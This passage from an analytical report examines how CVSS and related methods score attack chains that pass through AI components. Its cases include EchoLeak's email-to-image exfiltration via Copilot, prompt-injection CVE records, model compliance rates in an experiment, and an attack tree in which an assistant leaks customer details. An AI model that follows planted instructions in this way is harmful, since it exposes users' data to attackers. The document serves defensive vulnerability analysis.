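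In TicketOracle, the AI component's effect on security depends on what it is compared with. If an ordinary web form had passed addresses to the same fetching tool, the attack would have worked every time, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made the flaw harder to exploit than it would have been through a form. But a ticket site without an assistant would probably never have let visitors choose an address, since it could look up concerts by number, and compared with that site the AI component created the opening. Researchers would need to report both comparisons, because the first isolates the model's behaviour and the second shows the effect of adding an assistant.

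A good experiment would start with flaws that analysts had rated as minor before anyone tried to chain them, which would avoid the hindsight in the estimates for cases such as EchoLeak. The researchers could build four versions of each application, with and without the flaws and with and without an AI component. Attackers would have the same goal and time limit on each version, and every trial would begin in a fresh conversation. After ten failed attempts in a row, the upper bound on a model's true success rate is 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

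The version with an AI component but no legacy flaws would be the most informative. If attackers could do little harm in it, the legacy flaws would deserve most of the blame and most of the repair budget. If they could still do serious harm through the tools the model was allowed to use, that would support David C's view that susceptibility to prompt injection is the serious flaw. The researchers would also have to record how much damage each successful attack did, because a success rate reflects only exploitability, and attacks that succeed equally often can differ greatly in impact.

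## What vulnerability records and exploitation data show

Each experiment covers a few applications. Public vulnerability records cover far more software, and some come with evidence of real attacks. They are still a poor source for counting how often attackers combine minor flaws, because a CVE record normally describes one flaw in one product. A chain has no record of its own, and neither does a permitted feature that serves as a link.

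### How a chain appears in the records

A chain appears either as several separate records or as one record that covers only part of it. An attack on Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives employees remote access to their company's network, is an example of the first, although it did not pass through an AI component. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) describes how the security firm Volexity discovered the attack in October 2026. The attackers combined three flaws, one that let them skip the login, one that let them write a file to the device, and one that gave them full control of it. They then collected passwords and searched for keys to other machines.

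The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain Three Ivanti Connect Secure Flaws to Gain Unauthenticated Root Access* (2026) lists three CVE records for this chain. The login bypass scores 8.6, the flaw that gives full control 8.8, and the file-writing flaw 4.3. The 4.3 is reasonable for that flaw alone, because exploiting it requires a login, but in the attack the bypass had already removed that requirement. A team that went by component scores would still have treated the device as urgent, since two of the three flaws scored high.

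The number of records for this attack also changed during October, from one in the middle of the month to three at the end. On 13 October Adair wrote that a single CVE number covered both the login bypass and the code execution. By the end of the month the file-writing flaw had its own number, apparently for a step that the 8.6 record had previously covered.

Whether a chain gets recorded depends on who investigates. The Ivanti attackers had deleted evidence from the logs, and Volexity needed copies of the device's memory and disk to work out what had happened. Investigators working more quickly might have found only one flaw.

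Sometimes the connection between records emerges much later. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products and said that attackers had probably used all of them, but gave no details. CISA added three entries to its list of exploited flaws the same day. According to Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers*, researchers at the firm Huntress did not see attackers with a toolkit that seemed to use all three until January 2026. CISA later updated the entry for one of the three flaws to confirm that ransomware gangs were involved.

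EchoLeak shows the opposite form. Its five links share one record, which Microsoft classified only as injection.

### Records filed under prompt injection

MITRE's category for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is the obvious place to look for chains that involve a model. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gave a total of 19 records in it. Seventeen of these, described there or in an older copy of the listing, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, have scores from 4.3 to 9.8, with a median of 7.2. Two are critical, seven high and eight medium. These figures use CVSS 3.1 where a record has it and version 4 otherwise.

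| Product | What an attacker could do | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (2025 record) | Read a private issue | 6.4 | – |
| GitLab (2026 record) | Cause commands to run in another user's name | 7.3 | – |
| nnU-Net | Steer a bot that sorts bug reports | 7.2 | – |
| Context7 | Do harm through a connected coding agent | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code without the user's consent | 8.1 | 9.2 |
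| Eclipse Theia (two records) | Steal data or run commands, with the help of other features | – | 8.4 each |
| Windsurf | Get the model to follow planted instructions | – | 4.6 |
| Millie chatbot | Get forbidden or off-topic answers | – | 8.7 |
| MCP Calculate Server | Run code on the server | 9.8 | – |

People tend to request a CVE number when they have found a harmful use for a flaw, and most of these scores reflect that harm. So the absence of low scores doesn't mean that analysts consider susceptibility to prompt injection serious in itself.

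Two coding tools, Eclipse Theia and Windsurf, show this. In both, text from a project's files could reach the model as instructions. Analysts scored the Windsurf flaw and one of the Theia flaws identically on exploitability (the attacker's position, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges needed and the user's part in it) and differently only on impact. The Eclipse Foundation wrote that the Theia flaw, combined with other chat features, "enabled attack chains" that ended with the attacker stealing data or running commands of their choice, and it rated every kind of harm as high. The security firm Tenable, which issued the Windsurf record, described only a model following instructions and rated every kind of harm as low. The Theia flaw scored 8.4 and the Windsurf flaw 4.6. The products may differ in what their models can do, but the gap is about what one would expect if the Eclipse Foundation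 scored the whole chain and Tenable scored only its first step.

The record for the GitLab flaw scored at 6.4 is more typical in giving little detail about the attack route. In its one-sentence description, GitLab says that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It doesn't explain how the contents left GitLab, so a reader can't tell whether a second weakness was involved. In the vector, GitLab rated the harm to both confidentiality and integrity as serious. The score is still medium because GitLab judged the attack complex and assumed that the attacker needs an account and a victim's participation.

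GitLab's 2026 flaw has the same vector, except that GitLab rated the attack's complexity as low, and that difference alone raised the severity from medium to high. Complexity is hard to judge when an attack goes through a model. In the TicketOracle experiment, the same flaw was trivial to exploit with one model, but every attempt failed with another, and a vendor can change the model without changing anything else.

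A flaw's severity score can depend heavily on the version of CVSS used. The security firm VulnCheck scored a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, 9.0 under version 3.1 and 6.4 under version 4. In the version 4 vector, VulnCheck assigned all the harm to systems beyond Context7, as GitHub had done for Anthropic's Git server. VulnCheck made both assessments, so the gap cannot come from a disagreement between analysts. The gap matters for AI components in general because the damage so often happens outside the component that read the attacker's text. Version 4 does not always give the lower score. Amazon scored the flaw in its agent tools 8.1 under version 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.

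Some records in the category have little to do with chains. The Millie chatbot flaw scores 8.7, although its record says only that people could get answers the bot was meant to refuse and use up the company's paid access to a model. It is hard to see why that should rank so far above the theft of a private GitLab issue. The flaw in MCP Calculate Server, which scores 9.8, was that it ran text as code when asked to do a sum, and this would have been critical even if no model were connected to it.

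### What the category misses

Nineteen records is a tiny number and certainly an undercount of flaws in AI components. For example, SearchLeak was recorded as command injection. The three flaws in Anthropic's Git server are missing checks of familiar kinds, and the advisory for Cline's unauthorised release lists no weakness type.

An analyst may assign more than one category to a record, which could show the links of a chain. Only three of the 17 records have a second category. Both Theia records also list a weakness for loading material from an untrusted source, and the calculator's record also lists code injection. The categories are unordered, so they don't show which weakness led to which.

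The inconsistency comes partly from disagreement over what the flaw is. If the model is only a route to an old weakness, an analyst should file the old weakness. Someone who agrees with David C would file the prompt injection. Both choices are defensible, but while organisations choose differently, a search by category will find only part of the evidence.

The developers of nnU-Net, an image-analysis package, had set up a Claude-based bot that read bug reports from strangers, as Cline's developers had. GitHub's record gives the nnU-Net vulnerability a score of 7.2, with small losses of confidentiality and integrity, because the bot's permissions on GitHub only let it comment on reports and change their labels. Cline's bot also had narrow permissions, so a score of about 7 might have looked right for it too. But that score would have missed the most dangerous part of Cline's setup, which was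 that the bot shared a cache with a job that could publish software.

### Low-scored flaws that attackers have used

Evidence that attackers use minor flaws is much stronger for ordinary software. CISA has kept its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since November 2021, when it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, ordering federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by a set date. CISA reasoned that attackers do not use only critical flaws, and that some of the most damaging attacks had combined flaws rated high, medium or even low. It therefore selects flaws for the catalogue based on known exploitation instead of a severity score.

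Several entries from autumn 2026 fit that reasoning. Intruder's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026) covers a flaw in VMware ESX, which runs many virtual computers on one machine. The flaw lets an administrator take certain actions without being logged. Its score is 2.7 because the attacker must already be an administrator and the direct harm is slight. CISA still added it to the catalogue on 28 October. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day*, reports that attackers had used the flaw before a fix was available.

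An intruder can use this flaw only late in an attack, after gaining administrator privileges some other way, perhaps with just a stolen password. The flaw helps the intruder stay hidden, which gives them more time. CVSS gives little weight to this, so 2.7 is a fair application of its rules.

The severity of a flaw in WordPress, the website software, was more disputed. The flaw is a race condition in the way WordPress upgrades itself. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) reports that WordPress's own maintainers rated it low, while the security firm Wordfence gave it 8.1. CISA listed it on 3 November and gave agencies three days to fix it, according to the catalogue entries in *Weekly Security Brief* (Lee, 2026).

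| Flaw | Score or rating | Date listed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti login bypass | 8.6 | 13 October | 3 days |
| VMware ESX logging | 2.7 | 28 October | 14 days |
| Ivanti full control | 8.8 | 30 October | 3 days |
| Ivanti file writing | 4.3 | 30 October | 14 days |
| WordPress upgrade | Low (WordPress); 8.1 (Wordfence) | 3 November | 3 days |

CISA's newer entries refer agencies to a later directive, 26-04, and CISA gave them the most time to fix the two flaws with the lowest severity scores. That order makes sense for the Ivanti flaws. The company said it had released the fix for the login bypass first because it closed the "primary exploitation path", and once the bypass is fixed, only someone with a login can use the file-writing flaw. That flaw's low score was therefore a poor guide to its role in the attack, but it gave a fair idea of the danger left after the bypass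 was fixed.

Alum draws a stronger conclusion from the same period, arguing that attackers were after "position", which CVSS doesn't measure. Of the five exploited or actively probed flaws that the security company Suriq covered that week, four had a low score, a low rating from the software's maker or no score, while two flaws with scores of 9.8 had no reported attacks.

The argument about position is sound, but the week's figures support it only weakly. Suriq chose which flaws to cover, and Alum's chart leaves out the Ivanti flaw that scores 8.8, although attackers used it in the same chain as the 4.3 and CISA listed both on the same day. The fifth exploited flaw in the tally was a 9.8 that ransomware attackers were using two years after the vendor had fixed it. Testing whether low scores predict exploitation badly would require comparing the share of all low-scored flaws that attackers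 use with the share of critical flaws they use. Some minor flaws clearly matter in attacks, but these examples don't suggest that most do.

None of these flaws is in an AI component. They show that attackers combine weaknesses of different severity, as penetration testers had been saying for years, but they don't show whether an AI model makes this easier.

### Securin's 250 chains

The security company Securin claims to have direct evidence that attackers now put language models in the middle of older kinds of attack. It analysed 250 chains of weakness types, drawn from more than 2,700 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and more than 19,400 documented exploits.

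Securin doesn't publish its data or say how it selected the 250 chains, how many of them include a model, or whether anyone observed each chain in a single attack. An analyst can assemble a chain of weakness types from separate records, so the 250 chains don't necessarily represent 250 attacks.

Securin's three examples are more informative. In each, the company says, the model's output leads to a legacy weakness: SQL injection, server-side request forgery or stored cross-site scripting. All three have CVE numbers, but none is among the 17 records above, which is further evidence that CWE-1427 misses relevant flaws. Securin calls them "working exploit chains in production systems" but names no victim or incident. They are therefore evidence of real flaws in products that companies use, but not of recorded attacks.

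Securin is also careless about CWE-1426, a category on which its argument depends, describing it first as a failure to validate input and later as a failure to validate the model's output. It suggests that longer chains can be more stable when a model is involved, but gives no measurements. The TicketOracle results varied greatly between models, which makes this doubtful as a general rule.

### More records and fewer second opinions

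Vulnerability records are accumulating faster than anyone can examine them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000. October's Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, set a record with more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, according to *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited as latest Patch Tuesday* (Greig, 2026). The US National Vulnerability Database now scores only some of the new records.

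This matters for AI components because independent scores have often differed from the first one. NVD and Microsoft scored EchoLeak differently, as did NVD and GitHub for all three flaws in Anthropic's Git server. NVD was sometimes wrong, as with SearchLeak, but the disagreement at least showed readers that the score rested on a judgement. With fewer NVD scores, users of an AI framework will more often have only the assessment of whoever issued the record.

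The organisation that makes the product scored seven of the 17 prompt injection records. Outside organisations such as GitHub and VulnCheck scored six more. The remaining four concern Salesforce's coding tools, and CISA's analysts scored them because Salesforce had not. Salesforce had described each flaw in little more than a sentence, and this affected the scoring. CISA gave two of the flaws a 6.5, counting only small losses of confidentiality and integrity, yet in a separate field of the same records it marked their technical impact as "total".

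Some flaws get no score from anyone. Alum mentions one in Drupal Commerce, an online shop system, that had no CVSS score while the system's developers were warning that attackers were using it. A team that sorts its work by score has to decide where to put such a flaw, and the easiest place is the bottom of the list.

### What attackers are known to have done

Attackers can also use AI to find and join flaws, which is different from exploiting a model inside the target. The target may contain no AI at all, as in an attack like the one on Ivanti. If AI tools make it easier to try combinations of flaws, minor flaws of every sort may become more useful to attackers, and it may be less safe to delay fixing a flaw because its individual score is low.

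There are very few confirmed cases of criminals using attack chains that pass through a model inside the target. The vendors of the workplace assistants either found no attacks or reported none. Of the 17 prompt injection records, CISA marked 14 as having no known exploitation and two as having only a published demonstration, and the other has no entry. But CISA made each assessment within three days of the record's publication, and the listings show no later review. The assessments are good evidence that few of these flaws were under attack when they became public, but weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

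The Cline incident is the closest to a confirmed case of this kind of attack, but the only public evidence that the attacker went through the issue-sorting bot is one deleted issue. Proving that an attack went through a model requires the text the model read, which an attacker can often remove. CISA's catalogue, the main public list of exploited flaws, accepts only flaws with a CVE number. The advisory for the Cline release has none, so the incident could not be listed there.

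## How CVSS scores several flaws used together

FIRST now publishes a method for giving several vulnerabilities one chained CVSS score. The method works reasonably well for ordinary software but misses some of the harm when an attack passes through an AI component. Many people still believe that CVSS cannot score a chain, and testers complained in 2012 that it told analysts to ignore interactions between vulnerabilities.

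### The version 3.1 formula

Most published scores for AI components use CVSS version 3.1, which calculates a score from eight metrics. Four describe exploitability and three describe impact. The eighth, scope (S), records whether the harm reaches beyond the part of the system that the vulnerable component controls. A vector lists all eight in abbreviated form. For example, UI:R means that a user other than the attacker must do something, and C:H means a high loss of confidentiality.

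FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assigns a fixed weight to each value:

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85; low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes); high 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
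| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards agency that runs the NVD, sets out how to combine them:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
2. Combined loss L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
3. Impact = 6.42 × L if the scope is unchanged. If the scope changes, impact = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15.
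4. Base score = exploitability + impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Exploitability can contribute at most about 3.9 points before the final multiplication, and impact about 6.

NIST (2022) points out that nobody has had an independent measure of severity to check CVSS against, so FIRST's specialists maintain the equations based on their own expert opinion. A difference of a few tenths of a point between the score for a chain of flaws and the score for one flaw in it therefore means little.

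### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a formula of this kind. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), its developers sorted 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and ranked the groups with the method used to rate chess players. Five of the responsible committee's more than 30 members marked where one severity band ends and the next begins. A small adjustment separates vectors within the same group.

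The most important change for chains is that version 4.0 replaces scope with two sets of impact values, one for the vulnerable system and one for subsequent systems, meaning any others that the attack harms. Version 4.0 also adds a "passive" value for user interaction, which applies when a victim triggers the attack without knowingly doing anything risky.

Separate impact scores seem well suited to AI components, which often do damage in other systems. To assign them, the analyst has to decide where the component ends, and FIRST's examples support different answers. A redirect flaw in a website harms the visitor's browser, which counts as a subsequent system. But if an application already has a valid path to a shared resource, an attacker who abuses that path harms no subsequent system. Copilot has a valid path to its user's mail, which suggests counting stolen mail as an impact on Copilot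 itself. An analyst who sees the mail server as a separate system with its own access rules could reasonably disagree.

Practitioners find this scoring hard even without AI. In a forum post, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki software XWiki could not see how cross-site scripting harms a browser, since browsers already isolate web applications well from each other.

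Whether a loss counts against the vulnerable system or a subsequent one can move a score into another band. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak's version 4.0 score as "pending analysis", so any figure has to be calculated. Suppose an analyst records an easy attack over the network, passive user interaction and a high loss of confidentiality, with no other harm. The same theft scores 7.1 (high) if the loss counts against Copilot and 6.3 (medium) if it counts against a subsequent system.

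### The chaining rule

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities, but its user guide also covers attacks that use several. The analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability values with the most severe impact values in a single vector. FIRST says the analyst should also list each vulnerability and its own score beside the chained score. The analyst may add general types of flaw that are often part of such a chain, or describe conditions that must already exist. FIRST calls this guidance, "not a formal metric". The guide to version 3.1 also has a section on chaining.

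The guide's example has two vulnerabilities, A and B. A lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine do serious harm of every kind. B lets an outsider run code on the machine, with only limited effects, if a user does something to complete the attack. An outsider who exploits B can then act as a local user and exploit A. The guide calls this chain C.

| | Who can use it | Harm | Version 4.0 | Version 3.1 |
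|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Someone with an account on the machine | High | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| B | Anyone on the network, with a user's involvement | Low | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| C (B, then A) | Anyone on the network, with a user's involvement | High | 8.7 | 8.8 |

FIRST gives the 8.5 score for A's vector elsewhere in the guide but doesn't score B or C. The other figures are calculated using the closest equivalent values for version 3.1.

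The chained score matters most to whoever is responsible for B, because B, a medium flaw, lets an attacker reach a high one. Version 4.0 scores C only 0.2 higher than A, even though an attacker no longer needs an account, because both belong to the same one of the 270 groups and only the small adjustment separates them. In version 3.1, the difference is a full point. In cases like this one, a team that moves to version 4.0 will see chains score closer to their most severe component.

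Taken literally, the rule gives the wrong score for FIRST's own example. A requires no user interaction and B does, so choosing the least restrictive value of every metric would remove the user-interaction requirement and produce a critical score of 9.3. FIRST's vector for C keeps that requirement, which must be right because the attacker can't reach A without B. A better reading is that the analyst may drop a requirement only if exploiting an earlier flaw has satisfied it.

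Copying the first flaw's exploitability values would not work either. In the Quarkslab chain, the testers could plant their script without anyone's help, but an administrator later had to click a link. Scored as an attack that requires a basic account and one click, and that seriously harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, the chain would get 8.0 in version 3.1 if the scope is unchanged. It would get 9.0 if the analyst treats the administrator's browser as a separate component, as FIRST's examples do for cross-site scripting.

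### From an open redirect to EchoLeak

The chaining rule does not work well for an attack like EchoLeak. The flaws in EchoLeak have no separate scores, so the first two vectors below are assumptions about a simpler chain of the same type, made up of an open redirect on an approved site and a display flaw that makes the browser load an outside image without a click. The display flaw by itself might score 5.3 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N). Microsoft published the last vector.

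| | Vector | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open redirect alone (assumed) | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N | 2.84 | 2.73 | 6.1 |
| Redirect and display flaw (assumed) | As for the redirect alone, but with UI:N | 3.89 | 2.73 | 7.2 |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | As for the redirect alone, but with UI:N and C:H | 3.89 | 4.72 | 9.3 |

For the redirect, 1.08 × (2.84 + 2.73) is just over 6.0, which CVSS rounds up to 6.1. The display flaw removes the need for a click, which adds 1.1 points. The other 2.1 points all come from raising the loss of confidentiality from low to high. Neither flaw has that high rating on its own; it reflects what Copilot could read. An analyst who applied the chaining rule to these two flaws would get only 7.2.

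The NVD gave EchoLeak only 7.5 because it rated the impact lower, at 3.6 against Microsoft's 4.7 in GCVE's copy of the record. Changing the scope in the NVD's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and then adding a low loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. Both organisations rated the loss of confidentiality, the most important harm, as high. The NVD's scope rating is consistent with FIRST's advice about valid paths, which FIRST carried over from version 3.1.

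Microsoft's vector also includes temporal metrics, which in version 3.1 cover things that FIRST expects to change over time. Microsoft recorded that nobody had shown working attack code and that an official fix existed. Those values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, and the severity from critical to high, but headlines and databases use the base score.

Neither Microsoft nor the NVD counted the employee's part in the attack as user interaction. In its examples, FIRST tells analysts to record user interaction for stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker leaves a script on a page, because the victim has to open that page. An employee who asks Copilot a question that retrieves the malicious email plays much the same part. Recording this interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5, so an analyst could defend anything from 6.5 to 9.3 for the same chain.

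### Links that have no score

The permitted features in EchoLeak, reading strangers' email and loading images, have no CVSS values, so they can't be counted in a chained score. The chaining guidance lets an analyst describe them in the advisory as conditions that must already exist, but that description won't affect how a program sorts flaws by score.

Some flaws help an attack but do no damage by themselves. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) calls these "security deficiencies". One of its examples is a login cookie without the setting that stops scripts from reading it, a weakness that was also a link in the Quarkslab chain. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. In practice, the three experienced analysts consulted for the paper said that such deficiencies get a very broad range of scores, and the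 NVD has several entries for them.

I would expect an analyst who gives the missing cookie setting a low score to be thinking, reasonably, about the attack it might help.

### Harm that belongs to no single flaw

In EchoLeak, the most serious harm came from access that Copilot was deliberately given. Defenders of CVSS have two replies to the objection that component scores leave this out.

Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust a flaw's score to fit its own systems. An organisation that knows its assistant can load images through a certain redirect can change the redirect's values to no user interaction and a high loss of confidentiality, which raises the score to 9.3. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains how to make such adjustments. This works only for someone who has already found the chain. Microsoft's customers could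 not have done it for EchoLeak, because they didn't know about the gap in Copilot's filter.

Environmental metrics in version 4.0 are also less helpful than they look, because FIRST fills in any missing threat and environmental values with the most severe option. Stating how much an organisation needs confidentiality can therefore only lower a score or leave it unchanged. To raise the redirect's score, the organisation has to override the base values.

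The other reply is that the missing impact belongs to the prompt injection. If an analyst counts everything Copilot can read when scoring its susceptibility to prompt injection, that flaw has a high confidentiality impact, and the chaining rule produces 9.3. David C takes a similar position, and Microsoft probably scored it this way.

The hard part is deciding what the injection can achieve alone. If the attacker has no way to get data out and can only distort answers slightly, the same susceptibility scores 5.3 in version 3.1, with the scope unchanged and a low loss of integrity as the only harm. FIRST's user guide gives a similar example, in which a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who requests it. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody has established that the attacker has anywhere to use the password. (The vector printed for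 this case records a loss of availability instead, apparently by mistake.) If a local user can obtain the same password, the analyst counts full control, because that user can log in with it. By this reasoning, an analyst should give the injection a high loss of confidentiality only after learning of a way for the attacker to get data out.

For software libraries, however, FIRST says that someone who doesn't know which programs use a library should score it by assuming a reasonable worst case and stating that assumption, and that each product that includes the library then needs its own score. An MCP server is similar to a library because its author can't know what other tools will run beside it. An analyst could have scored Anthropic's Git server by assuming that the model also had a file-writing tool, and stated this in the record. This seems the best way to apply the existing rules to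 a tool that many AI components share. The vendor of a finished product such as Copilot knows what the model can reach, so it has less need to make assumptions.

Even a correct score for the injection doesn't show how serious the other flaws in the chain can be. The team responsible for the forwarding service in Teams would still see a minor flaw unless the record listed it beside the chained score. FIRST recommends listing it this way, but EchoLeak's record doesn't.

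### When a model complies only some of the time

Version 3.1 defines attack complexity by conditions beyond the attacker's control and rates it either low or high. A model's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions is partly beyond the attacker's control, but it varies by degree, as the TicketOracle results showed. Changing EchoLeak's complexity from low to high would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5.

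CVSS 4.0 splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the work of getting past defences, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must hold in the vulnerable system. FIRST's example of the first is defeating a memory protection, and its example of the second is repeating an attack until it wins a race condition. Prompt injection can resemble either. An attacker who rewrites a message to get round a model's safety training is defeating a defence, while one who resends the same message until the model happens to comply is doing something closer to winning a race. The distinction makes the vector more informative, but it doesn't change the score when only one of the two applies, because high complexity and a special requirement lower the score equally.

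FIRST allows several base scores for one vulnerability if it behaves differently on different platforms. Its example is a flaw that is easy to exploit on an old operating system but hard to exploit on a newer, better protected one. A vendor could similarly publish a separate score for each AI model its product supports. If only one score appears, FIRST requires the highest, so an application that lets customers choose the model would get the score for the most compliant model.

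### How little CVSS separates attacks on models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applies CVSS and three other rating systems to 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven kinds. Most metrics barely varied, and the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Attack complexity varied most, although the researchers thought it needed finer levels. They propose adding success rates to severity scores.

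Their CVSS scores for three of the seven kinds of attack took only four values. All 16 attacks that extract data from a model or test whether it was trained on certain data scored either 6.8 or 8.6. The eight evasion attacks, which alter a text slightly to mislead a model, scored either 5.9 or 7.5. Within each of these groups, only the attack complexity metric differed, so the ranking depended entirely on whether complexity was rated low or high.

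Scores for the prompt injection attacks vary more, from 5.9 to 9.3, so "minimal variation" fairly describes many of the metrics but not every set of scores. Low variation also doesn't prove that a metric is faulty. Nearly all the attacks arrive over a network, and a metric that records this is correct even if it doesn't help rank them.

The scoring method calls for some caution. Three language models chose the metric values, and the researchers averaged the results and checked the reasoning. This approach matched the official CVSS vector for seven of nine known vulnerabilities, but those scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. Some of the printed scores are also wrong. Four jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its own rules) have identical vectors, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1. Another is printed as 5.4 (medium), but the formula gives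 3.7 (low). These mistakes don't affect the main finding, which is about the metric values, not the total scores.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated all eight prompt injection attacks as causing a high loss of integrity and at most a low loss of confidentiality. This is their most useful result for chains, though they don't emphasise it. EchoLeak was rated the opposite way, with a high loss of confidentiality and at most a low loss of integrity. The researchers were rating techniques described in papers, with no particular mailbox or customer database behind the model, while Microsoft was rating a product. One of the eight techniques scores 9.3, the same as EchoLeak, so the same score can describe a manipulated answer or a stolen document.

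### How far analysts agree

Analysts often disagree about ordinary flaws too. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The study focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, partly because these metrics depend less on the surrounding system than the impact metrics do. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network".

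Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Problems with the metrics explained more of the errors than the participants' experience did. Another possible cause is that 30% of the full sample had never read the CVSS documentation. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

Earlier studies found similar disagreement. Holm and Afridi, whom Wunder and colleagues cite, found that 38% of evaluations put a flaw in a different severity band from the NVD's. Allodi and colleagues left scope out of their study because even the designers of CVSS had trouble agreeing on it. Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two EchoLeak scores.

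Microsoft and the NVD also often disagree. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares 40 vulnerabilities and finds that 263 of 320 metric values match (82.2%), an average of about 1.4 differences per vulnerability. EchoLeak has two. None of these studies looked at chained scores. Analysts are unlikely to agree more about a chain, since they must make the same judgements and also decide which flaws belong to it.

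Readers will see fewer of these disagreements. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a vulnerability if the organisation that submitted it had already scored it. heise's *CVSS* (2026) reports that a government inspector had called the second scores mostly unnecessary and that dropping them would save $800,000 over two years. heise considers the independent scores valuable because vendors tend to play down flaws in their own products. That fits SearchLeak, where Microsoft's score was the lower of the two, but not EchoLeak, where it was the higher. Anyone can still email NIST to request a second score for a particular vulnerability.

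## Models that score a whole attack path

FIRST's chaining method combines vulnerabilities, but an attack through an AI component also depends on permitted features and on how the model behaves. Attack graphs and attack trees can include all of these as steps, and they show what an attacker needs before each step and gains from it. Security researchers have drawn such diagrams of ordinary networks for more than twenty years, and some now draw them for AI applications. They can use a diagram to calculate a path score, which rates a whole route from an attacker's entry point to a harmful goal.

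### Attack graphs and attack trees

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with an intruder achieving a goal. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) report in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* that red teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They automated the work with model checking, which searches the states a system can reach for any that break a given rule, such as that no outsider ever controls the database. Each way of breaking the rule is an attack.

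A defender can then look for the smallest set of measures that blocks every path. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known fast method always finds the exact answer, so Sheyner and Wing settle for approximate answers in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a faster tool that works from facts and rules. A fact might be that a web server has a known flaw, or that the firewall lets outsiders reach that server. A rule might be that an attacker who can reach a flawed program over the network can run code with that program's privileges. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, and MulVAL applies the rules until nothing new follows. The tool assumes that attackers never lose one privilege by gaining another, so it doesn't have to try the same steps in every possible order. It analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines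 in about 16 seconds.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network whose workstations had four known flaws. Only one flaw let an outsider reach users' files. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. The administrators fixed the first flaw and could leave the others, so they didn't have to restart the machines. Looking at whole paths can therefore lower a flaw's urgency as well as raise it.

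An attack tree is a related diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into steps. Here is a tree for the invented shop, assuming that its assistant can also send email:

- Customers' details reach the stranger. All three steps must happen, in this order:
  1. The stranger's message reaches the assistant.
  2. The assistant follows the message and looks up other customers' accounts.
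  3. The details leave the shop. Either of these is enough:
     - The assistant emails them to the stranger.
     - The assistant puts them in an image address. Both of these must be true:
       - The assistant can show images.
       - An approved site forwards requests to other addresses.

The tree uses the three standard connectors. OR means any one of the items below it is enough, AND means the attacker needs all of them, and sequential AND means the attacker needs all of them in a fixed order. Closing the forwarding page would remove the image route but leave the email route open. The forwarding page is the only legacy weakness in the tree, so it is the only item likely to have a component score.

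### Multiplying probabilities along a path

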